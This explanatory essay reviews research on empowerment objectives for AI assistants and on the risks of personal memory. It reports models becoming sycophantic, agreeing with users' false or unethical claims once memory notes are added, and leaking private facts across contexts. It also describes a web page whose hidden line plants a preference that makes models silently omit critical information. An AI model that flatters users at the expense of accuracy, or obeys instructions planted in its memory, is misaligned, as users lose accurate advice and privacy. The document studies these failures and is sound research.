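On a grid with two boxes, the new method did about as well as the old one. On harder grids with up to ten boxes, it did much better than the old one, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Myers and colleagues also tested the new method in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The "human" cook was a program trained to imitate human players. The table shows average scores.

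| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the user's reward | The 2020 method | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In one kitchen, the empowering assistant learned to wait until the other cook had put an onion in a pot and then add another to the same pot, though a different pot was nearly full. This is a good result for the method, but a weak test of it against inference, because the assistant that inferred rewards hardly beat random moves in any kitchen and so can't have been inferring them very well. The experiment also didn't include any real people.

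### Are all goals equally likely?

More options are useful only if they include something the user wants. Myers and colleagues proved a connection between the two on the assumption that she is no more likely to want one situation than another. Formally, they draw her reward function evenly from all the ways of dividing a fixed amount of reward among the possible situations. They also assume that she could eventually reach any situation, and that she tends to choose better actions more often than worse ones. If the assistant looks far enough ahead, then

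average reward ≥ (e / β) × √(effective empowerment)

where β measures how reliably she chooses the better action. Raising her empowerment therefore raises a floor under her average reward. But this is an average over all the goals she might have had, so the theorem gives no guarantee about the goal she does have.

Users are more likely to want some outcomes than others. Suppose an assistant can unlock one of two doors for a hungry user. One leads to a kitchen with two chairs, the other to a warehouse with 64 empty parking bays. If empowerment depends only on the places where she could end up, the warehouse scores 6 bits and the kitchen 1, so an assistant that maximises empowerment opens the warehouse.

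Two papers from late 2026 prove that this can happen in general. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) show that in worlds with a limited number of states, empowerment sets a lower bound on how well an agent can adapt to an unknown reward, provided that rewards favour no particular direction. If rewards do favour some directions, a highly empowered state may give no benefit at all. Three of the paper's four authors also worked on the 2024 theorem. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) compare two interfaces. One gives the user wide influence over things that matter to none of her possible goals, and the other lets her attain all of those goals. An assistant that maximises empowerment can prefer the first.

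Mutual information also doesn't measure whether people get what they were trying to get. If each button in a lift always takes passengers to its own wrong floor, they have as much empowerment as they would in a lift that works.

Treating all goals as equally likely is itself a population prior, and a poor one, since hardly anyone wants to stand in bay 27. An assistant could do better by knowing that people get hungry, without knowing anything about this user. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose something along these lines, inspired by Amartya Sen's work on what people are able to do and be. They measure a person's power as

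power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where C(g) is the chance that she would attain goal g if she pursued it, reduced for delay, and the sum covers a wide family of possible goals. Setting ζ above 1 favours a few reliable prospects over many doubtful ones. They would derive the goals mostly from statistical data about people in general, and so avoid needing data about each user. Their working hypothesis is that an assistant could be both safe and useful without forming any beliefs about what a particular person is after. They also describe a compromise in which the assistant learns a user's actual goals and gives those more weight.

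### Writing up to the next decision

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that suggest code while a programmer types. These assistants often begin well but continue into parts of the program where they can only guess what she intends. If she accepts the whole suggestion and the guess is wrong, she has to go back and fix it. The paper's method, Empower, trains the assistant to write the obvious code and stop before it has to guess.

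Empower starts with existing programs. It picks a random point in one and uses an ordinary language model to estimate how likely each following piece of text is, given everything before it. Empower multiplies these probabilities together and keeps the longest stretch from that point whose product stays above a threshold. It then trains the assistant to write that stretch and stop.

The same procedure would work on a message to a restaurant. Suppose the greeting has a probability of 0.95, "I'd like to book a table" 0.9, "for four on Friday" 0.9, and "at half past eight" 0.4. The running product is 0.95, 0.86, 0.77, and 0.31. With a threshold of 0.5, the training text ends after the third step, so the assistant learns to leave the time to the user. Small doubts also add up when nothing important is at stake. If every step had a probability of 0.95, the text would end after 13 steps.

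Predictability is linked to empowerment because the mutual information between a person's next words and the later text can't exceed the entropy of those next words. If her next words are easy to predict, writing them gives her little influence over the result, so the assistant may as well write them. But words that are hard to predict don't necessarily give her much influence. It's hard to predict whether a programmer will name a variable "total" or "running_sum", and the choice makes no difference to what the program does.

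Ellis and colleagues tested Empower with 18 people. Each person worked on one of two programming problems, first alone and then with each of two assistants in random order. One assistant used Empower, and the other was the same model without the training, with its output cut off after 20 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant was which.

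| | Empower | Untrained, 20 tokens at most |
|---|---|---|
| Would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| More relevant suggestions | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted, per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The difference in relevance could easily be chance (p = 0.24), but the other differences Ellis and colleagues tested were statistically significant. Empower's acceptance rate was 31% higher, but it made so many fewer suggestions that people accepted about 17 from it and about 21 from the other assistant. The study is decent evidence that programmers like an assistant that interrupts them less and stops sooner. It doesn't show whether they would prefer one that knew their habits, because the study didn't include one.

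In the larger, simulated tests, a language model took the programmer's place on 554 problems. It accepted or rejected each suggestion and added up to ten tokens of its own each time. The table shows the percentage of problems it solved.

| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Empower | Trained to write the next 20 tokens | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2 | 9.7 | 17.0 |
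| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 8B | 21.8 | 16.7 | 19.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 14B | 24.9 | 14.5 | 17.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6 | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 8B | 17.8 | 8.6 | 10.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 14B | 17.0 | 8.8 | 10.1 |

Empower ranked first in every comparison. Ellis and colleagues report an average gain of 192% over a trained baseline, but the gain over the 20-token method is that large only in the top row. In the other rows, it ranges from 31% to 151%. The paper also omits the obvious comparison with the simulated programmer working alone.

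The training data matter even more for the question of personal knowledge. Empower learned from solutions to 4,138 other problems, written by the same language model that later played the programmer. So in the simulations, the assistant had trained on thousands of examples of its own user's work. The rival methods that involved training had the same advantage, so the comparison with them is fair, but these results can't show that an assistant does well with a user whose work it hasn't seen. The results from the 18 participants are better evidence for that.

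### Predictable to whom?

Empower doesn't model what a user wants, but it needs an estimate of what she will write next, which comes from a language model trained on text by many people. Suppose a user who eats no meat is typing a shopping list that so far reads "onions, garlic, tomatoes, minced". If most people would continue with "beef", the method treats her decision as already made, and the assistant suggests beef, which she has to delete.

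One reply is that the model also reads what she has written so far. If tofu and lentils are at the top of the list, it is much less likely to suggest beef. She can also ignore a suggestion, which takes a second or so. But Ellis and colleagues hope to extend the method to assistants that carry out predictable actions automatically, and she would have more reason to complain if the assistant bought beef than if it only suggested it. A model trained on her own writing would predict her choices better, as Gwern wants, but then the assistant would be using privileged knowledge.

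People's preferences also influenced the choice of threshold. Ellis and colleagues set it at about 0.8 in the simulations, but at about 0.06 in the user study because people in a pilot study tended to prefer that setting. In the restaurant example, the assistant would stop before "for four on Friday" under the stricter setting, but would carry on and fill in the time under the looser one. Users differ on how much an assistant should decide for them.

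### Users who want fewer options

Some of the best things people do reduce their options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that can travel to far fewer places on holiday after having a child. They say an assistant shouldn't stand in the way of having children, and list such interference as perhaps the main risk of maximising empowerment. The same problem arises in small matters. Someone who asks for a table on Friday wants a booking, and a list of forty restaurants with free tables would give her more options but also more work.

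Heitzig and Potham have a partial answer, because their measure allows for human error. The more options a person has, the more likely she is to pick the wrong one, so beyond some point adding options reduces her power. In a simple model, the best number of options is (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β again measures how reliably she chooses. With ζ at 2, the value they favour, the best number is about 6 if her β is 2 and about 19 if it is 3. The assistant would therefore have to know its user's β.

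Even the shorter menu may not be what she wants. With a β of 2, she would pick correctly 88% of the time from two options and 60% of the time from six. Six options still score higher on their measure because it counts everything she could have had, but she may only care about getting the dinner she came for.

They also argue that their assistant wouldn't hover forever like the copilot. It might ask her to confirm an irreversible order, but it would eventually obey, because a goal it never lets her reach adds nothing to her power. In one example, a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and the assistant asks for confirmation once.

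It is hard to tell from users' approval whether an assistant leaves them enough control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, found that users gave higher ratings to interactions with more potential to disempower them. This supports using an objective other than satisfaction, but it also makes the 78% preference for Empower weaker evidence that it empowers users. The study also suggests that assistants which remember a user's values might be less likely to distort her judgement, in which case knowing the user could help her stay in control.

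### Who loses the table

An assistant could keep a user's options open by booking tables at four restaurants for Friday and cancelling three at the last minute, but other people would find all four full in the meantime. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case, in which a manager's assistant keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms and leaves the rest of the team nowhere to meet.

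Yang and colleagues measured how often an assistant reduced a bystander's empowerment on small grids that the bystander shared with the user, compared with an assistant that acted at random. The assistant that maximised the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. An assistant that inferred the user's goal reduced it in 49% to 96%. The gap was widest when the assistant could freeze the bystander in place. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference, while the empowerment-maximising one allowed for people moving about.

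So the problem affects single-user assistants in general, and empowerment made it less common in these tests. Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the two people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the bystander had lost out, this helped the bystander in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer of her goals. Somebody still has to decide how much weight to give the bystander, because that can't be determined by measuring the user's options.

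### What are the options in a piece of advice?

Researchers can say which outcomes a person's actions lead to on a grid or in a program, because those outcomes are squares or text. The outcomes are much less clear when a user asks whether to accept a promotion that would take her far from her elderly father.

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) make part of this easier in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*. Their method turns written descriptions into lists of numbers, so that "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" count as nearly the same situation. In simple games its estimates closely followed the true values, and it also worked on web browsing and tool use. But the method measures the AI agent's empowerment, not a user's, and the descriptions it uses are of a game, a website or a database that exists outside the conversation. The outcomes that matter to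 the woman with the promotion will happen in her life over the next ten years, and no assistant has a record of those.

A designer might count the assistant's replies as the outcomes instead. Suppose the user is equally likely to write that she is leaning towards going or staying, and the assistant agrees with whichever she writes. Her message then determines the reply, so her empowerment is 1 bit, the maximum for two possible replies. If the assistant thought the move was a mistake and told her so whichever she wrote, her empowerment would be 0.

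## What goes wrong when an assistant knows its user

An assistant is *sycophantic* when it agrees with its user or flatters her at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. An assistant with a memory can do this before she has given an opinion. Suppose the woman with the job offer sounded keen to go last month, and now asks neutrally how elderly people cope when a child moves away. An assistant that remembers her enthusiasm may leave out the bad news. Even Gârbacea wants accuracy to stay the same for everyone, so it matters whether learning about the user makes that harder.

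### Does a profile make an assistant more agreeable?

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 US college students use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks. Five models then answered requests for personal advice, with and without a student's history, and a language model judged whether each answer said that the person asking had done anything wrong. With a memory profile drawn from the student's chats, overly agreeable answers rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. For Llama 4 Scout, they rose by 25% with the conversations themselves but didn't change significantly with the profile. GPT 5.1 didn't change significantly with either.

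The students also rated explanations of political topics. The explanations leaned further towards a student's own views only when the model had accurately inferred those views, and the shift was a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. GPT 4.1 Mini's inferences were somewhat accurate for 71% of the students, and Claude Sonnet 4's for 45%.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, wrote 3,298 messages to tempt models into agreeing, each tailored to one of 953 invented users. They counted agreement as inappropriate only when the user's claim called for correction or qualification. Across 14 models, putting the matching user's profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Because the messages were written to provoke such agreement, ordinary use would probably present far fewer occasions for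 it.

Some of this effect did not depend on knowing the user. In the same experiments, a conversation with a different invented person also raised inappropriate agreement, while a long analytical text lowered it slightly. Similarly, Jain and colleagues found that synthetic conversations with no particular person made Llama 4 Scout 15% more agreeable and Gemini 2.5 Pro 9% more agreeable. Perhaps models become more agreeable whenever their context reads like a personal chat.

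Kelley and Riedl (2026) found more mixed results in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*. They gave nine models descriptions of invented users, including traits such as age, education and personality, and compared the answers with those given without a description. The descriptions generally made the models offer more emotional validation. But when giving personal advice, the models became less likely to accept the user's account of her problem, and used her traits to suggest another way of seeing it. In debates, they became more open to the user's position. On factual exam questions, the descriptions did not systematically make them more sycophantic. Models that gave in did so because the user challenged the answer, regardless of how she was described.

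### Why the results differ

A description of someone's personality gives a model no reason to change its answer about enzymes, but a profile can give it one when the question touches something the user believes. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) includes questions containing a false claim related to the user's profile, and scores models from 0 to 100 for resisting it. GPT-4o-mini scored 81 without memory of the user and between 38 and 44 with each of four memory methods. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 89 to between 56 and 62. So accuracy seems fairly safe when the profile is irrelevant to the question, but much less safe when it shows which answer the user would like.

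That doesn't quite explain everything, because Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, found losses even on questions whose answers don't depend on the user. They tested 13 models on standard maths, common-sense and general-knowledge questions, giving them a user profile, retrieved memories, both or neither. The profile lowered accuracy most consistently. But they had reworded the questions as conversational messages that might trigger personalisation, which may be why their results look worse than Kelley and Riedl's.

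The two studies of personal advice also reached different results. Kelley and Riedl used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and chose cases in which other readers had blamed the writer. Adding user descriptions made models more comforting and more hesitant, but no less likely to blame the user. Jain and colleagues, whose measure comes from earlier work on the same forum, found large increases in agreement. Kelley and Riedl had restated each quarrel in neutral language, which removes the writer's slant, and their users were random combinations of traits. Jain and colleagues built their profiles from two weeks of a user's real conversations. A model may side more easily with a person it has that much material on, though neither study tests this directly.

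The profile's position also matters. Of the arrangements Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried, putting a matching profile directly before the message had the largest effect, so an assistant that reads the profile much earlier may be less affected.

An assistant's behaviour also depends on the model. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 well-known findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. The newer models had largely stopped abandoning correct answers when challenged, but they were more likely than older ones to praise whatever the user said she liked. This would fit GPT 5.1's good result, and it also fits the pattern in which facts hold up better than judgements about the user.

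Newer models still give in to users in some settings. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) tests conversations in which a caregiver wants a worse course of action than the recommended one. In conversations where GPT-5.6 Sol began with sound advice but went wrong by the fifth turn, its first bad answer agreed with the caregiver's choice 76% of the time, and 79% when it also had a description of the caregiver. Claude Sonnet 5's did so about 76% of the time with or without the description. These figures don't measure how often the models went wrong, only how often their bad answers sided with the caregiver. The description evidently added little to the effect of the caregiver's stated wish.

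### What a memory keeps

Suppose a user tells her assistant that a small lie to a restaurant hurts nobody, and the assistant disagrees and explains why. Afterwards, the memory system saves only this note: "User thinks small lies to businesses are fine". The next time she raises the subject, the assistant can see her opinion but not its own objection.

To test this, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (*Recalling Too Well*, 2026) took science, medicine and ethics questions with known answers and generated conversations in which a user voices a misconception that points to a wrong answer. The ethics questions offered a choice between a moral and an immoral action, and came from a collection that excluded controversial norms. A model then answered each question with access to either the whole conversation or the notes that one of three commercial memory systems had taken from it. The table shows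 how often GPT-5.2 switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it could answer correctly on its own.

| What GPT-5.2 had | Science and medicine | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

GPT-5.2 got 95% of the ethics questions right with no notes or conversation, but 56% with Mem0's notes, when random guessing would get 50%. The notes averaged 47 tokens, perhaps three dozen words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.6% to 40.2% on the same comparison.

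These are shared values, since the people who judged the original stories largely agreed about them, yet a line or two about one user was often enough to displace them. A model might take such a note as a hint to answer as the user would. Bensal and colleagues varied the notes and the surrounding instructions separately and found some support for this, since the instructions alone raised sycophancy on the ethics questions by about a third. Replacing the conversation with notes raised it more, by about 55%.

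Omissions from the notes affected the results. When the assistant in the original conversation had pushed back instead of supporting the user, Zep's rate on ethics fell from 25% to 16%, which suggests that its notes kept some of the objection. Mem0's rate hardly changed, from 44% to 42%. Memory could also help. When the user had been right and the model would have been wrong on its own, the model followed the notes to the correct answer in 72% to 87% of the ethics cases.

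### Preferences that have expired

An assistant's note about a user can be out of date by the time the assistant uses it. Suppose a user always books dinner for nine o'clock, then mentions that she has started a job at a bakery and has to be at work by four in the morning. She hasn't said anything about dinner, but most people would guess that nine is now too late, because they know that people need to sleep before an early shift.

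Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened* (2026) describes a study of such cases, with nine models and 27,720 items. An AI system writes the Barlark blog, so the figures are second-hand. When users said outright that a preference had changed, the models followed the change almost perfectly. When an event only implied the change, they followed it between 2.2% and 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.3% for people. The models did worse than guessing because they kept choosing the old preference. More time to reason did not solve the problem.

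People do well here because they know what a new job or a new baby usually does to someone's life. That knowledge isn't in the user's profile, and without it an assistant can't tell whether the profile still applies. So even an assistant with a complete record of a user's tastes depends on the same general understanding of people that it would use with a stranger. According to Barlark, some of the models had this understanding and correctly worked out in their reasoning what the event meant for the user, but they were no more likely than the others to act on it.

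When the researchers presented the exchange as an ordinary conversation instead of an evaluation, accuracy rose by 52 points, so assistants in daily use may do much better than the headline figures. But in that setting the models also began to override preferences that users had stated explicitly. A user who says she still wants dinner at nine, despite the bakery, should get it.

Other preferences lapse without any event or announcement. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) uses records of what real users engaged with online, and finds that models often bring up interests such as shipping a car or planning a cruise after the user has moved on. A preference can also be current but apply only in another context. In *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), one user asks an assistant in a personal session to work on one task at a time, and the assistant retains the preference but not the fact that it applied only to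 personal matters. Keeping notes in a file helped assistants follow changes over time, but didn't help them keep work and personal preferences separate.

### Who else can use a profile

The same carelessness about context creates a privacy problem. A user drafting a letter with a colleague looking on won't want the assistant to mention her antidepressants. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 models let facts from one part of a user's life affect answers about another. The median model failed on 53% of these items, and on 97% of a second set that tested whether stored beliefs made it sycophantic. Pulipaka and colleagues had searched for items that made models fail, so the figures don't measure how often models fail in everyday use, but they show that the failures are easy to find in current designs.

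A profile is also useful to people who want something from the user. An assistant that knows she fears being a bad daughter can take that fear seriously when it explains the job offer, but a care-home company with the same profile could write an advertisement that exploits it. Assistants can build such a profile from very little conversation. Jain and colleagues cite work by Peters and Matz in which language models inferred personality traits from conversations of 15 turns.

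There is less evidence on how much a profile adds to persuasion. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people discussed their opinions with a chatbot over several turns. Their opinions barely changed, while the chatbot's changed more. Personalisation enlarged both shifts, and exchanges about people's own experiences were the most likely to change either side's position. A company or campaign that sets out to persuade, and can try many messages on many people, might well be more persuasive than a chatbot in one conversation.

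Outsiders can also write to the assistant's memory. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tests web pages with a hidden line that plants a preference for short answers without caveats. Later answers from a Gemini model left out a critical item in 93% of cases, compared with 21% after the same page without the line. The figures were 84% and 7% for a DeepSeek model, and 34% and 11% for a GLM model. At least 97% of the omissions came with no sign that anything was missing. The models also silently left out critical items when users had asked for brevity themselves, though the effect was largest for planted preferences.

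### Do the remedies work?

One reply is that an assistant should use what it knows about the user only when relevant. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) has the model write "Apply" or "Suppress" for each earlier conversation before it answers. *PairPref* (2026) tests whether a model can make such decisions by keeping the user's preference and request the same and changing only the situation, so that the preference should guide one answer but not the other.

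Hu and colleagues found that memory systems fetch notes even for unrelated questions, and that models then give the notes more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. Filtering or compressing the notes helped somewhat, but often made the assistant worse at questions where it needed them. Pulipaka and colleagues found only a weak relation between how well models ignore irrelevant memories and how well they use relevant ones. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates on the first, and Claude Opus 4.5 did best on the second.

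A stricter rule would keep the assistant from using stored facts about the user to answer factual questions. On Bensal and colleagues' science and medicine questions, GPT-5.2 would have scored about two percentage points higher under this rule than with Mem0, but the rule would not have helped on the ethics questions, where the damage was. It would also be dangerous for the user on warfarin, because how much ibuprofen she can take is a factual question whose answer depends on her medication.

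An assistant would do better to separate facts about the user that change the correct answer from her opinions about what that answer is. "Takes warfarin" is a fact of this kind, while "thinks statins are a scam" is an opinion. Some notes are harder to classify. For example, many people who say they are allergic to penicillin turn out not to be, but an assistant still shouldn't treat the allergy as a mere opinion.

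The most encouraging results come from changing how memory systems take notes. Bensal and colleagues tried keeping the assistant's side of the conversation as well as the user's, and summarising the whole history instead of extracting snippets. Both changes substantially reduced sycophancy, and the assistant remembered facts at least as well as before. They tested the changes on one memory system and measured the reduction on conversations they had generated themselves, so real users may benefit less.

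Gârbacea proposes letting users see and correct what an assistant has stored, as do Bose and colleagues. This should work for mistakes the user can recognise. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) describes a memory system that recorded the assistant's own suggestion about audiobooks as the user's preference, though she had never accepted it. When asked to buy another audiobook, all four assistants tested followed the supposed preference without checking. If she had seen the note, she would have known to delete it. Grush (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time*, recommends cleaning out stored memories regularly, but he bases this on his own experience.

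There is better evidence that corrections work once a user makes them. When the user in Bensal and colleagues' conversations admitted her mistake, the sycophancy rate on ethics questions with Mem0 dropped from 42% to 7%. But a user has to know that she was mistaken, and one who believes that antibiotics cure colds will see nothing to correct in a profile that says "believes antibiotics cure colds."

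Her ratings would be an even weaker safeguard. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three datasets of people's choices between answers and found only a modest overall preference for agreement. But on Arena, when users made wrong claims about moral or personal matters, the more agreeable answer won more often, by 23 percentage points. In another dataset, collected from people in five countries to study differences in values, the less agreeable answer won slightly more often. An assistant that learned from the Arena users' votes would have some reason to side with them even when they were wrong about such matters.

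An assistant can ask about preferences that may no longer hold. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes settled preferences, which an assistant should act on, from doubtful ones, which it should check, and revised ones, which it should drop. The baker's dinner time became doubtful when she mentioned the ovens, so the next time she wants a table, the assistant could ask whether nine o'clock still suits her.
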